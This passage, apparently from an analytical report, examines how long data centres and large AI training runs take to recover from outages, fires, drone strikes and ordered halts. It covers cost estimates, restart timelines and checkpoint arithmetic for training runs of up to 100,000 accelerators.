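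Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* that shedding load is often the wrong remedy for metastable failures because it treats the symptom. They attribute these failures to parts that each try to recover sensibly but disrupt one another, combined with a poor choice of which work to do first. In their simulated retry storm, a server can handle 35 requests per step, 30 new ones arrive each step, and clients retry every four steps. Exponential backoff prevents the collapse but makes clients wait longer. They prefer to have the server queue retries separately and handle first attempts before them, which can prevent the collapse without that delay.

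They also describe a cluster manager at a large gaming company that kept switching between too many and too few active servers. AWS's load balancers did something somewhat similar when they repeatedly removed and restored healthy machines. Limiting incoming requests would not by itself have stopped that.

AWS is adding large-scale tests of lease recovery. These could be especially useful because any long DynamoDB outage, not just one caused by the same rare fault, could cause as many leases to expire.

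### What the outage cost

The best-known estimate of the economic loss comes from Parametrix, which monitors cloud services and sells insurance against their failure. Its *AWS us-east-1 Outage* (2025) estimates that US companies lost $500 million to $650 million, based on monitoring more than 7,000 online services. A few days earlier, the company had suggested that lost business and downtime worldwide might run to billions, according to Reinsurance News. The two estimates don't necessarily conflict, because the later one covers only the United States.

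CyberCube, which models cyber risk for insurers, estimated insured losses alone at $38 million to $581 million. It expected losses near the low end because services had recovered quickly and Amazon might reimburse some customers. Using a computer model of insurers' portfolios, CyberCube estimated that the outage had affected more than 2,000 large organisations and nearly 70,000 in total, as Asia Insurance Post's *Insurance loss estimated for outage at AWS* (2025) reports. It released the loss estimate three days after the outage, before insurers could have had a full picture of the claims.

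Insured losses are usually much smaller than economic ones because many policies pay only after a waiting period. For failures at a supplier, that period is often eight hours or more, and policies may also cap the payment, according to Actuarial Review's *Amazon AWS and Microsoft AFD Outages*. Of more than 570 service providers affected by the outage, 38% were running again within five hours, 59% within eight and 79% within twelve, according to a Moody's analysis cited by Zywave (2025). With an eight-hour waiting period, about three in five could have claimed nothing. Moody's cautioned that hours of downtime don't translate directly into lost revenue.

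None of these estimates separates the cost of the original fault from the cost of the recovery. Parametrix divides the outage into a severe first phase of 2 hours and 36 minutes, which matches the time DynamoDB was unreachable, and a patchier second phase of 7.5 hours. The effect of the second phase depended on which zones a customer used, whether the customer needed to add machines automatically, and when its busiest hours fell, so many customers probably lost less per hour than in the first phase.

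The slow recovery determined whether some of Parametrix's customers received any money. The company's policies for this region typically have a waiting period of three hours or longer, and it added the two phases together when it calculated claims, according to Insurance Edge's *Parametrix Estimates AWS Outage Costs* (2025). The first phase alone was 24 minutes too short to trigger a three-hour policy.

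## Restorations that took months: South Korea and the Gulf

The outages in London, Virginia and Portland left the buildings standing and most of the equipment usable, and nearly all services were back within hours or a few days. Recovery took far longer after a fire at a South Korean government data centre in September 2025 and Iranian drone strikes on AWS's Gulf regions in March 2026. Both events destroyed equipment and data, but they also involved deliberate shutdowns. Staff in Korea switched off hundreds of undamaged systems, and firefighters in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) cut the power to a burning building. Only the delay caused by those shutdowns is relevant to what an ordered halt would cost.

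### The fire in Daejeon

The National Information Resources Service (NIRS) runs computer systems for South Korea's ministries and agencies. On the evening of Friday 26 September 2025, a lithium-ion battery exploded at NIRS headquarters in Daejeon during replacement work on the uninterruptible power supply (UPS). The fire destroyed all 384 UPS batteries and took firefighters almost 22 hours to put out.

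The site housed 647 systems. The fire directly damaged 96 of them, and staff switched off the other 551, about 85% of the total, to stop the fire from spreading, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Full-Scale Fire Recovery Underway... Government to Sequentially Restart NIRS Computer Systems (Comprehensive)*. The country lost its main government portal, Government24, and its automated reporting of infectious diseases. Visitors to the government complex in Seoul could not get in with their mobile IDs.

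The first steps of the restart were quick and followed the usual order of a cold start. Cooling and humidity control were working again at 05:30 on 28 September, eleven and a half hours after the fire was out. By 07:00, staff had restarted more than half of the network equipment and 763 of the 767 core security devices. They planned to start the 551 undamaged systems in sequence once the network was stable, checking each service as it came back.

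### How fast each group returned

BEST Magazine's *South Korea data centre fire halts 647 government services* reports that 73 services were running again by 16:00 on 29 September, less than three days after the fire began. Restoration then slowed. The Asia Business Daily's *'NIRS Fire'* put the total at 163 on 7 October, and the number restored did not pass half of those affected until 17 October.

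These running totals count burned and switched-off systems together, but they still give a minimum for the undamaged systems that had not returned. Even if every restored system had come from the undamaged group, the number still off would be 551 minus the total restored:

| Date | Days since the fire | Systems restored | Share of all systems | Undamaged systems still off (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
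| 29 September | 3 | 73 of 647 | 11% | 478 |
| 7 October | 11 | 163 of 647 | 25% | 388 |
| 13 October | 17 | 284 of 709 | 40% | 267 |
| 17 October | 21 | 357 of 709 | 50% | 194 |
| 24 October | 28 | 481 of 709 | 68% | 70 |
| 14 November | 49 | 696 of 709 | 98% | 0 |

At least 70% of the undamaged systems were therefore still off after eleven days, and at least an eighth were still off after four weeks. The true shares were higher if staff had restored any of the burned systems by those dates.

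Only 13 systems were still down on 14 November, so at least 83 of the 96 burned systems had returned within seven weeks. Some undamaged systems must have come back between the fourth and seventh weeks, so the slowest of them took about as long as many of the burned ones.

Restarting an undamaged server doesn't take a month. The delay probably arose because many undamaged systems depended on storage, power or network equipment in the burned part of the building. Smoke may have added to it, because smoke leaves corrosive dust that workers have to remove before they can safely switch a server on. Government systems also rely on one another, so a working system can be useless until a burned one is restored.

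The total rose from 647 to 709 because NIRS had been working from an incomplete list. Its own management system, N-TOPS, was also down, and officials could count the affected systems accurately only after restoring it. They announced the new total on 9 October, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Number of Systems Affected by NIRS Fire Revised to 709*. For almost two weeks, the count used to plan the restart was 62 systems short. An operator can avoid this problem cheaply by keeping an off-site list of its systems, with their owners and dependencies.

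### The order of restoration

The government ranks its systems in four grades, with the most important and most heavily used in grade 1. Staff generally restored the higher grades first:

| Grade | Systems | Restored by 17 October | By 24 October | By 14 November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 78% | 85% | 100% |
| 2 | 68 | 60% | 76% | 99% |
| 3 | 261 | 56% | 70% | 98% |
| 4 | 340 | 41% | 62% | 98% |

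About half of the grade 1 systems were back by 1 October, when the overall recovery rate was around 15%, according to Bizhankook's *Fire at the National Information Resources Service*. By 13 October, 31 of the 40 were back, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Government Computer System Recovery Rate Reaches 40%*. The newspaper's count was still 31 four days later, although staff had restored 73 lower-grade systems in the meantime. The remaining nine probably ran on burned equipment or depended on it, in which case staff could not restore them until replacements were ready, despite their high priority.

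The first official estimate was too short. *Recovery from South Korean data centre fire to take longer than expected* (Lee, 2025) reported that on 29 September the government expected to need up to a month to restore the 96 burned systems. *Restoration Rate of Government Network Systems Reaches 67.8%... 'Munseo24' Service Resumes* (The Asia Business Daily) reported that 228 systems of all kinds were still down after four weeks, including six in grade 1.

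Staff finished the work at Daejeon on 14 November, six days ahead of a later target. They were moving the last 13 systems to another government centre in Daegu and aimed to have them running by the end of the year, about three months after the fire, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Full Restoration of National Information Resources Daejeon Center Systems Completed*. By late October the police had booked five people for professional negligence, according to w.media's *South Korea DC fire* (2025).

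### Files with no second copy

The fire also destroyed G-Drive, an online storage system where civil servants kept their working files. It held about 858 terabytes and had no backup at another site. Staff could reinstall a burned system's software on new machines and load its data from a backup, if one existed. They could recover only the G-Drive files that people had also kept elsewhere, such as on their own computers or in email.

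Lee describes major gaps in the government's backups, and Bizhankook reports criticism of its disaster recovery arrangements. These gaps also help explain the long wait for systems whose data survived. A system with a running duplicate in another city can switch to it within minutes, but one with only a stored copy of its data has to wait for new equipment, installation and testing.

### The strikes on the UAE and Bahrain

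AWS has one region in the UAE and another in Bahrain, each with three zones. At about 16:30 UAE time on 1 March 2026, what AWS at first called "objects" struck a data centre in one UAE zone and started a fire. The fire department shut off the building's power supply and its generators, which would otherwise have restored the power automatically. Firefighters often cut the power because live equipment can electrocute them or reignite the fire.

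More than five hours later, AWS was still waiting for permission to turn the power back on, according to its status update *Mar 01 9:41 AM PST*. It expected restoring connectivity to take several hours after that. AWS was then treating the event mainly as a power cut at one site.

The following day, AWS confirmed that drones had struck two of its facilities in the UAE and damaged one in Bahrain by exploding nearby. The strikes caused structural damage and disrupted power, and water used to fight the fires damaged more equipment. Two of the three UAE zones were badly impaired and one Bahrain zone was down.

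Some services could recover without repairs to the buildings. Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), a copy of AWS's status updates, describes changes to the storage service S3 that would let it run on the equipment still working. AWS concentrated on S3 and DynamoDB because so many other services depend on them. It also prioritized the tools customers use to copy their data out of a region. But virtual machines and disks in the damaged zones had to wait for repairs to the buildings.

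### A lengthening estimate

AWS's forecasts grew from hours to months, and its last one gave no date for a full return:

| Date (UTC) | Area | AWS's estimate or finding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March, 14:09 | One UAE zone | Recovery is "multiple hours away" |
| 2 March, 09:03 | One Bahrain zone | Many hours |
| 2 March, 14:23 | One Bahrain zone | At least a day |
| 3 March, 00:22 | Both regions | Prolonged recovery |
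| 30 April | Both regions | Several months |
| 15 September | One UAE zone and all of Bahrain | Data held only there is beyond recovery |

The first entry comes from IsDown's *Increased Error Rates* (2026), and the next three come from Pingoru. AWS changed its estimate from "many hours" to "at least a day" as it listed the work required: repairing the building, the cooling and the power systems, coordinating with local authorities and keeping staff safe. The early estimates were based on the assumption that engineers could fix the fault as soon as the power returned.

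In late March, Amazon said that the conflict had disrupted its Bahrain region for the second time in a month, and another strike followed on about 1 April, according to Yahoo Finance's *Amazon's cloud business in Bahrain damaged in Iran strike, FT reports*. According to Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, Bahrain lost a second zone in April, which took the whole region offline. The UAE's third zone was working normally on 2 March, but AWS listed it among the affected zones in September.

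By the end of April, AWS was giving the same forecast for both regions, according to Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* (2026). Some work in the UAE was still running normally, but in Bahrain, according to MongoDB's *Impaired Cluster Operations*, the database company's customers could no longer change their databases, move them or restore them from backups held there. Pingoru still lists the Bahrain incident as resolved on 21 April, after 50 days and 12 hours, so the date a status page closes an incident can be a poor measure of restoration.

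In September AWS said in a notice on StatusGator that it could not restore anything held only in the first UAE zone to be struck, though it was still working on the other two zones and replacing equipment. It had also "exhausted every option" to recover data that customers had not moved out of Bahrain in time, according to Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026). AWS promised its next update on the UAE "in the coming months" and its next on Bahrain in early 2027. If nothing changes before then, the Bahrain region will have been out of service for at least nine months.

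### Who paid

Amazon waived all usage charges for March in the damaged regions, a move that Network World's *Amazon waives entire month's AWS charges after Iranian drone attack* (2026) calls highly unusual. Ars Technica's *Amazon stuck with months of repairs after drone strikes on data centers* and DroneXL's *The $30,000 Drones That Cost Amazon $150 Million* (2026) both put the waiver's value at about $150 million, though the figure does not appear to come from Amazon's accounts. AWS's revenue was $42.2 billion in the second quarter of 2026 (Haranas, 2026, *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). By that estimate, the waiver was worth about 1% of an average month's revenue that quarter.

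Billing was still suspended at the end of April. If Amazon had continued to waive $150 million a month until mid-September, the total would have been close to $1 billion. Amazon probably lost much less revenue than that, because many customers moved to other AWS regions and paid for the same work there.

Waived charges also exclude the cost of rebuilding. DroneXL gives a baseline of about $12 million per megawatt of capacity for a new data centre, before any equipment. At that rate, a 30-megawatt building would cost $360 million, more than twice the March waiver. Insurance is unlikely to help much. DroneXL quotes a specialist at the insurance broker Gallagher who says that policies don't cover an active war.

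Customers bore the cost of moving their systems and of whatever they lost. The strikes disrupted UAE banks, the payment app Alaan and the ride-hailing company Careem. Careem moved its systems overnight and resumed operations, according to Ars Technica, while the data centres it had used stayed damaged for months. A well-prepared customer's outage can therefore be much shorter than its provider's.

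### Why some losses became permanent

Whether customers could recover their data depended mostly on where they kept copies. The UAE notice covers only data held in a single zone, so customers with copies in other zones still had a chance of recovering their data. InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) reports that copies in several zones did not help in Bahrain, because the damage there exceeded what AWS's multi-zone services can withstand.

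Storing data in several zones protects it well against faults that happen separately. Suppose each of three zones has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being destroyed in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance of losing all three is one in a billion. If there is also a 1-in-10,000 chance of a war that destroys all three, the risk of losing every copy is about 100,000 times as high. A fourth copy in another country would reduce that risk much more than one in the same area.

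Timing also mattered in Bahrain. Two of its three zones were still working on 2 March, when AWS first suggested that customers copy data out of the region. The next day it strongly recommended moving whole workloads. Customers had several weeks to act before the region went completely offline, and AWS says most did. Some of the others must have thought it reasonable to wait for a repair on 2 March, when AWS expected it to take "at least a day".

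Data residency laws, which require certain data to stay in a particular country, can prevent customers from keeping a copy abroad, where it would be safest. AWS advised customers to consider regions in the United States, Europe or Asia Pacific, subject to these requirements. The UAE, for example, restricts the transfer of health records abroad. AWS has only one region in each of the two Gulf countries, so a customer that had to keep its data at home could not put a second copy in another AWS region and would have needed another provider or a site of its own. South Korea's government did not have this problem because it already had a second centre in Daegu.

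Spare equipment affects how long recovery takes, but it can't restore data that has no surviving copy. NIRS could move some systems to Daegu while it repaired Daejeon. AWS has to replace much of its Gulf equipment during a chip shortage, which may slow the work, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon's Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks* (2026).

Repairs also require safe access to the site. In Daejeon, workers were restarting equipment within a day of the fire's end. In the Gulf, the late-April truce was so uncertain that starting repairs was risky, according to Tom's Hardware, because another strike could destroy the new equipment. A long wait can also make the damage worse, because wet electronics keep corroding. Engineers may have lost some drives that they could have saved in the first week.

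### Delays from destruction and delays from the shutdown

Most of the time lost in both cases came from destruction:

| Delay | Main cause | Would it follow an ordered halt of an undamaged site? |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for the Daejeon fire to go out | Destruction | No |
| Replacing or moving the 96 burned systems | Destruction | No |
| Restarting and checking the 551 switched-off systems | Both | Yes, but probably for a much shorter time |
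| Waiting for permission to restore power in the UAE | Shutdown for fire safety | Only if someone else controls the return of power |
| Restarting the UAE zone after permission | Shutdown | Yes |
| Months of repairs in the Gulf | Destruction and further strikes | No |
| Permanent loss of data at both sites | Destruction | No |

The 551 Korean systems that staff deliberately switched off are the hardest to interpret. Their recovery time is better treated as an upper limit on how long a precautionary shutdown takes to reverse. Many stayed off for weeks, but they had to restart in a building with a burned server room and no working UPS batteries, and they probably depended on some of the destroyed equipment. The 73 services that returned by the Monday afternoon are a closer guide to recovery from an ordered halt, although even they could not restart until a 22-hour fire was out.

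The Korean case gives one reason to expect a slow restart even at an undamaged site. Hundreds of separately owned systems had to start in a workable order, and the organisation restarting them didn't have a complete list. A similar government centre could have the same problem restarting after an ordered shutdown. The problem would matter less at an AI training site, where one company usually runs most of the machines and can prioritise the jobs itself.

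In the UAE, the strike and the power cut affected the same building, so we can't tell from the eventual recovery time how long recovery from the power cut alone would have taken. The best available figure is AWS's forecast that it would take several hours once it had permission. That is close to the nearly five hours Google needed in London, but AWS made the forecast before it had announced the full extent of the damage.

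The wait for permission to restart adds to total outage time but not to restoration time. If a fire service, a court or a regulator has to approve the restart, the company can't promise its customers a return time, however fast its engineers can restart the site.

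## What a large training run loses when it is stopped

An AI training run should be easier to restart than a government data centre or a cloud region, because one developer usually controls the whole job and the software regularly saves its progress. If the run is halted, the developer still loses some work and needs time to restart, while the accelerators sit idle.

The accelerators in a large run normally work in lockstep. Each one processes its share of the training data and calculates a gradient, a set of small corrections to the model. The accelerators then combine their gradients, update the model and begin the next step together. If one fails, the others must wait, and the whole job usually restarts from its last checkpoint. Recovering from a shutdown of the entire run is therefore much like recovering from the failure of a single chip, which developers of large models do every day.

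### What a checkpoint holds

A checkpoint mostly contains the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and the state of the optimizer, the program that adjusts them. Adam, a common optimizer, keeps two running averages for every parameter. *FFTrainer* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the size of a full checkpoint as 16 bytes per parameter, 12 of them for the optimizer. At that size, a trillion-parameter model needs a 16-terabyte checkpoint.

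The rest is small but necessary. The run's position in the training set lets it resume without skipping or repeating data. *MoFa* (2025), by the AIH Training Team, also lists the seeds of the random number generators, which let engineers reproduce the run exactly.

A checkpoint doesn't hold the open connections between machines, the programs compiled for the accelerators or the training data waiting in memory. The software has to recreate all of these at every restart.

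### A 504-accelerator cluster over 55 days

Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) gives unusually detailed measurements of what a training run loses when it is stopped. Lablup supplies the management software for a cluster it runs with SK Telecom and three other companies. The cluster has 504 accelerators in 63 servers. The main job trained a 102-billion-parameter model on 60 of the servers (480 accelerators), leaving three as spares.

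Over the 55 days that Lablup analysed, 23 runs ended abnormally. Lablup found each run's last checkpoint by looking for a burst of writing to storage, then measured the time from that checkpoint to the end of the run. The runs lost an average of 0.98 hours each, or 22.6 hours in total.

This measurement ends when the run stops, so it does not include the restart. Lablup separately measured the time taken to load checkpoints and training data, which averaged 33 minutes over 20 restarts. Adding the two figures gives a loss of about an hour and a half for a typical stop, or some 730 accelerator-hours. At that average, the run lost 35 hours to all 23 stops, or 2.7% of the 1,294 hours of training.

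Operators ended some of the 23 runs themselves shortly after a checkpoint and lost only three to six minutes of work, while unexpected failures late in the interval between checkpoints wiped out two to three hours. Stopping a run soon after a checkpoint can therefore avoid most of the loss.

Loading was slow even though the storage system had spare capacity. It delivered an average of 151 gigabytes a second, about a fifth of its maximum of 700. The checkpoint was only about 1.3 terabytes, so even if each of the job's six groups of servers had read a full copy, delivering all six at that rate would have taken less than a minute. Most of the 33 minutes must have gone on reading training data and on other overheads. Read requests spent 57% of their time waiting in a queue, and near the end of every restart only a few servers were still loading. Lablup concluded that a faster storage network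 would probably not help much.

Staff often caused longer delays than storage did. When people restarted the job by hand, the median gap in training was 3.3 hours, and the longest was 53 hours because some failures happened at night or on weekends. Automatic restarts had a median gap of 1.9 hours, but only four of them succeeded. In one case, nobody had renewed the software licences after a hardware replacement, which left fewer than 60 servers available and made the automatic restarts fail for hours.

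An early problem with the same cluster shows why operators should rehearse restarts at full size. Starting the job with all 60 servers at first took more than eight hours, because the servers overwhelmed the storage system with small, scattered requests. Tests with two to four servers had not revealed the problem. Engineers cut the starting time to under eight minutes by reorganising the files and adjusting the storage.

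### The steps of a restart

*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports how long a much larger job at Meta took to restart. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the same process at ByteDance, which owns TikTok. The table combines their figures with those of Lablup and of Zhao and colleagues, so the rows come from different systems and do not add up to one restart.

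| Step | Measured time | Needed after an ordered halt? |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the fault | 2 to 60 s with active checks; about 10 min if the software waits for a timeout | No |
| Find replacement machines | Up to 5 min at 98,000 accelerators | Only if machines fail or the job has given them up |
| Set up the software on each machine | 13.5 min from scratch; 7 s if it is ready in advance | Only if machines have lost their setup |
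| Rebuild the communication groups | 17 s at 16,000 accelerators; about 200 s at 98,000 | Yes, if the programs have ended |
| Load the checkpoint and data | Median of 31 min on Lablup's cluster | Yes, if the programs have ended |
| Run the first step | About 200 s, compared with 20 s for a normal step | Usually |
| Recompute lost work | On average, half the time between checkpoints | Only if the run did not save first |

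A fault can be hard to detect because a stuck accelerator may not report an error while the others wait for its gradient. Common training software times out after about ten minutes by default, so ByteDance checks its networks and machines every few seconds instead of waiting for the timeout.

Communication groups are the sets of accelerators that exchange data during each training step. One accelerator usually belongs to several groups, because developers divide both the model and the data. Before training can resume, each accelerator has to locate the others in its groups and connect to them. Of the steps in the table, this one grows most clearly with the size of the run.

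The first training step after a restart is slow because the software compiles parts of the program and fetches the first batches of data. The run then repeats the steps it had completed since the checkpoint. It has fully recovered only when it reaches the point where it stopped.

Meta needed up to 10 minutes to restart 98,000 accelerators, not counting the recomputation, while Lablup's cluster took three times as long just to load 480 accelerators. Engineering effort and storage design seem to matter more than size, at least in this range. However, Meta's figures are less certain than they look, because Salpekar and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat the largest tests.

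Checking whether it is safe to continue can take much longer than the restart. On an earlier Meta job, silent data corruption (wrong results with no error message) and similar numerical faults caused 37 interruptions. Engineers traced them to seven machines, and the investigations took from several hours to several days. If an operator halts a run because of doubts about the model's behavior, the investigation could easily be the longest part of the stop.

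### How often to save

Frequent checkpoints reduce the work a stop can destroy, but each one may interrupt training. The share of time that a run loses to saving and recomputing is roughly

δ/*T* + *T*/(2*M*)

where *T* is the time between checkpoints, δ is how long each save holds up training, and *M* is the average time between failures. The first term is the cost of saving. The second comes from failures, which on average happen halfway between two checkpoints and so destroy *T*/2 of work every *M* hours. The restart itself doesn't appear because it takes the same time whatever *T* is.

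As *T* grows, the first term falls and the second rises. Their sum is smallest when the two are equal, at

*T* = √(2δ*M*)

Engineers call this the Young–Daly rule. On Lablup's cluster, a save took an estimated 18 seconds during the main phase of training, and a run ended abnormally every 56.2 hours, or 202,320 seconds. The best interval between saves was therefore √(2 × 18 × 202,320), or about 2,700 seconds (45 minutes). Staff were saving every 133.5 minutes, which by the formula lost 2.2% of training time, compared with 1.3% at the best interval. In the last phase they saved every 81.5 minutes, which brought the loss close to its minimum.

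The rule assumes that failures are equally likely at every moment, which Lablup's records don't quite support, and it becomes less accurate when failures are very frequent. But it explains why the largest runs need a different way of saving. Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes with 100,000 accelerators. If each save still took 18 seconds, the best interval between saves would be just over three minutes, and the run would lose about 18% of its time to saving and recomputing.

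ByteDance's ByteRobust system avoids this by copying data out of the accelerators while they continue to compute. In a test with 16,384 accelerators, each save held up training for only 0.02 seconds. With that delay and a failure every 18 minutes, the best interval between saves would be under seven seconds. This is less than one 20-second step, so the run should save after every step.

Ordered halts hardly affect how often a developer should save a run's progress. A run that fails every 18 minutes fails 560 times a week, so one extra stop a week would not justify saving more often. But a developer that has reduced the overhead of frequent saving to cope with those failures also loses less when someone orders a halt.

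### The price of one halt

In an example based on Meta's figures, a run with 100,000 accelerators saves its progress every 100 steps of 20 seconds each, or about every 33 minutes. A sudden halt therefore loses an average of 16.7 minutes of work, and restarting takes 10 minutes. At an assumed price of $3 per accelerator-hour, the run costs $300,000 an hour, or $5,000 a minute.

| Cost | 1-hour halt | 1-day halt | 2-week halt |
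|---|---|---|---|
| Work lost since the last checkpoint | $83,000 | $83,000 | $83,000 |
| Restart | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Accelerators held idle | $300,000 | $7.2 million | $100.8 million |
| Total | $433,000 | $7.3 million | $100.9 million |
| Share from lost work and restart | 31% | 1.8% | 0.1% |

Idle time is the largest cost in all three cases, and it exceeds the cost of lost work and the restart combined once the halt has lasted 27 minutes. A one-minute false alarm would cost about $138,000, 96% of it from lost work and the restart. These percentages stay the same at any price per hour.

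The way the run stops changes the fixed part of the cost considerably:

| How the run stops | Lost work and restart | Share of a 1-hour halt | Share of a 1-day halt | Share of a 2-week halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software halt just after a save | $50,000 | 14% | 0.7% | 0.05% |
| Sudden software halt | $133,000 | 31% | 1.8% | 0.1% |
| Sudden software halt, with Lablup's average loss and loading time | $459,000 | 60% | 6% | 0.5% |
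| Power cut, with London's restoration time added | $1.6 million | 84% | 18% | 1.5% |

The last row adds London's restoration time of 4 hours and 48 minutes. A training site might recover faster because it has fewer separate services to restore, but the row leaves out any accelerators that fail to restart. With these figures, a one-hour power cut costs over four times as much as a one-hour software halt of the same run.

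The developer may be able to avoid some of the idle cost during a software halt by using the accelerators for other work, such as answering customers' requests, if the order allows it. If the machines stand idle, the electricity saved is probably worth little compared with the price of the equipment. The example also leaves out what the developer loses by finishing the model later. In a close race between companies, this loss could matter more than anything in the table, but it too grows with the length of the halt.

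A 90-day run at this size and price would cost $648 million. The lost work and restart after one sudden software halt would cost about 0.02% of that. Two weeks of idle time, comparable in length to OpenAI's 2026 training pauses, would add about 16%.

### Halts compared with routine failures

Large training runs usually survive abrupt stops. Meta trained its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 accelerators, and Lablup cites Meta's count of 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. One ordered halt would have raised that count by about a quarter of a percent.

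Later jobs have lost little time to similar disruption. Salpekar and colleagues describe a recurring job at Meta that used about 32,000 accelerators and had 678 unexpected interruptions, but still spent 95% to 97% of its time on productive training.

Developers also stop their own runs on purpose. Over three months, Wan and colleagues counted 9,582 restarts that ByteDance staff made to change code or data. These were 17% of all incidents on the company's training platform, which ran about 778,000 jobs of all sizes in that time. Two of ByteDance's largest jobs used 9,600 accelerators each. Staff deliberately restarted one 20 times in three months and the other 31 times in one month, about once a day. Both jobs reached as much as 97% productive time.

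ByteDance stops a run immediately for urgent fixes. To avoid extra stops, it holds less important changes until the next failure, for up to 24 hours by default, and applies them during the recovery. An operator with a non-urgent reason to halt could also wait for the next failure, or at least for the next checkpoint.

At 100,000 accelerators, the comparison depends on how well the run handles ordinary failures. Salpekar and colleagues calculate that a conventional run with a failure every 18 minutes and a 10-minute restart each time would be productive only 44% of the time, even before counting recomputation. In the example above, the lost time would cost $4 million a day. Meta's newer method raises the productive share to 80%, but the run would still lose $1.4 million a day. The fixed cost of one sudden software halt is about equal to what such a run loses to ordinary failures in a little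 over two hours.

By the same numbers, ten false alarms a day, even very short ones, would roughly double the improved run's daily losses, while one a month would add very little. Routine failures are a poor guide to long halts, however, because engineers normally keep the interruptions short and know they will be allowed to restart.

### Recovering in seconds

Several recent systems shorten recovery from ordinary failures by keeping more of the run's state ready to use.

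FFTrainer, by Zhao and colleagues, copies each machine's unique data to a neighbouring machine's memory after every step. It also installs all the software in advance and opens connections while the model loads. PHOENIX, by Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026), keeps similar copies and replaces a failed machine with a spare without ending the whole job. *Leto*, by Kim, Kim and Kim (2026), deals with failures that stop a program but leave the hardware usable. It stores the model outside the training program, so a prepared replacement on the same accelerator can take over.

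Meta's method, FT-HSDP, divides a run's accelerators into groups that each hold a complete copy of the model. Its full-scale test used 12 groups of 8,192 accelerators each. When one group fails, the other 11 pause briefly and then continue. The failed group later copies the current state from a healthy one.

| System | Accelerators in the test | Recovery time | Time with the older method |
|---|---|---|---|
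| Leto | 64 | 16 to 19 s | 88 s |
| FFTrainer | 128 | 29 s | 994 s |
| PHOENIX | 512 | About 30 s | About 150 s |
| ByteRobust, for a change of code | 16,384 | 65 s | 768 s |
| FT-HSDP | 98,000 | About 3 min of stalling | About 10 min |

The gains are not directly comparable because each team chose its own baseline. Software setup took 813 of the 994 seconds in the FFTrainer comparison, and an operator could avoid that delay by installing the software beforehand. Leto's baseline already included checkpoints in memory and prepared spare machines, so its improvement is more impressive than it looks from the ratio. Kim and colleagues also estimate that Leto would keep a run with 131,072 accelerators productive more than 95% of the time, but this estimate comes from a simulation in which none of the failures needed new hardware.

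Most of these times also describe the loss of one machine or group while the others keep the model in memory. ByteRobust's figures for a code change come closest to an ordered halt, because the change restarts the training program on every machine. The restart took 65 seconds when the job kept its machines and their software, and almost 13 minutes when it released them and had to request them again. An operator who expects to lift a software halt soon can therefore save time by leaving the machines assigned to the job.

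### Copies that disappear with the power

Storing copies in a neighbouring machine's memory protects a run well when machines fail separately. Xie and colleagues consider a run of 100,000 steps with one extra copy of each piece of optimizer data. They estimate that, if machines fail independently, the chance of losing both copies of any piece is about 1 in 78,000. They warn that the failure of a shared switch or power unit can destroy both copies at once, and recommend keeping them in separate racks.

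Storing copies in separate racks doesn't help if the whole site loses power, because the cut erases the original and every copy at once. The run then has to restart from its last checkpoint in permanent storage, which may be much older. FFTrainer makes a complete checkpoint only occasionally, for example every 500 steps. At 20 seconds a step, that is every 2.8 hours, so a site-wide power cut would destroy an average of 1.4 hours of work. In the example with 100,000 accelerators, the lost work would cost about $420,000 instead of $83,000.

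The better a system handles everyday failures, the less reason its operator has to save to permanent storage. In one PHOENIX test, the run saved a permanent checkpoint only once every 5,000 steps, or just under three hours. Leto worked best with 32 steps between checkpoints, while the systems it replaced needed one every 11. Both choices make sense for ordinary failures, but they increase the amount of work lost in a rare site-wide power cut.

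ByteRobust reduces the risk by also keeping copies on solid-state drives, although a sudden power cut can damage those too. Meta's run was spread over four buildings and each group kept a full copy of the model, so losing one building would leave other copies intact. But a power fault that stopped all four would erase every copy in memory, and the run would return to a permanent checkpoint up to 33 minutes old.

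Anyone who orders a power cut can avoid most of this loss by having the run save first. A save on Lablup's cluster took an estimated 18 to 32 seconds. Larger models need more time unless their storage is proportionately faster, but a few minutes' warning would probably be enough. A software halt doesn't erase the copies held in memory, as long as the operator leaves the programs holding them running.

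### What reinforcement learning adds

Most of these measurements come from pretraining, in which a model learns from a fixed collection of text. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grading program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. A run of this kind has more to restore than the contents of an ordinary checkpoint:

- the unfinished attempts, including everything the model has written so far
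- the finished attempts that are waiting for a score or for the next training step
- the task environments, such as virtual machines with half-edited files and running programs
- the copies of the model that generate attempts, which must match a known training version
- the grading programs and any other models that the run uses for comparison

The simplest way to restart is to restore the model, discard the unfinished attempts and begin those tasks again. This loses little work when an attempt takes a minute, but more when agents are involved, since they may work on one task for hours. Suppose that 60,000 of the 100,000 accelerators are generating attempts that each last two hours and began at different times. On average, the attempts are half finished when the run stops, so it loses 60,000 accelerator-hours, worth $180,000 at the assumed price. That is more than the combined cost of the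 lost work and restart in the pretraining example.

Discarding unfinished attempts can also distort the training. Long attempts are more likely than short ones to be in progress when the run is stopped. If the run is stopped often and the discarded attempts are replaced with new tasks, the model will train on too few long attempts. Restarting the same tasks reduces this problem, but the new attempts may turn out differently because the model chooses its words partly at random.

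Saving the environments takes more effort than saving the model. The operator has to record each virtual machine's disk and memory at the same moment as the text of the attempt, or the text may not match what has been done on the machine when the attempt resumes. Some of the state may be outside the operator's control, for example if the task uses someone else's website or database.

A software halt can avoid most of this by freezing the environments and the model together. But the longer the freeze lasts, the more connections and temporary passwords expire, as the leases did in Amazon's Virginia outage. After several days, the operator may have to discard the unfinished attempts anyway.

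## OpenAI's training pauses of 2026

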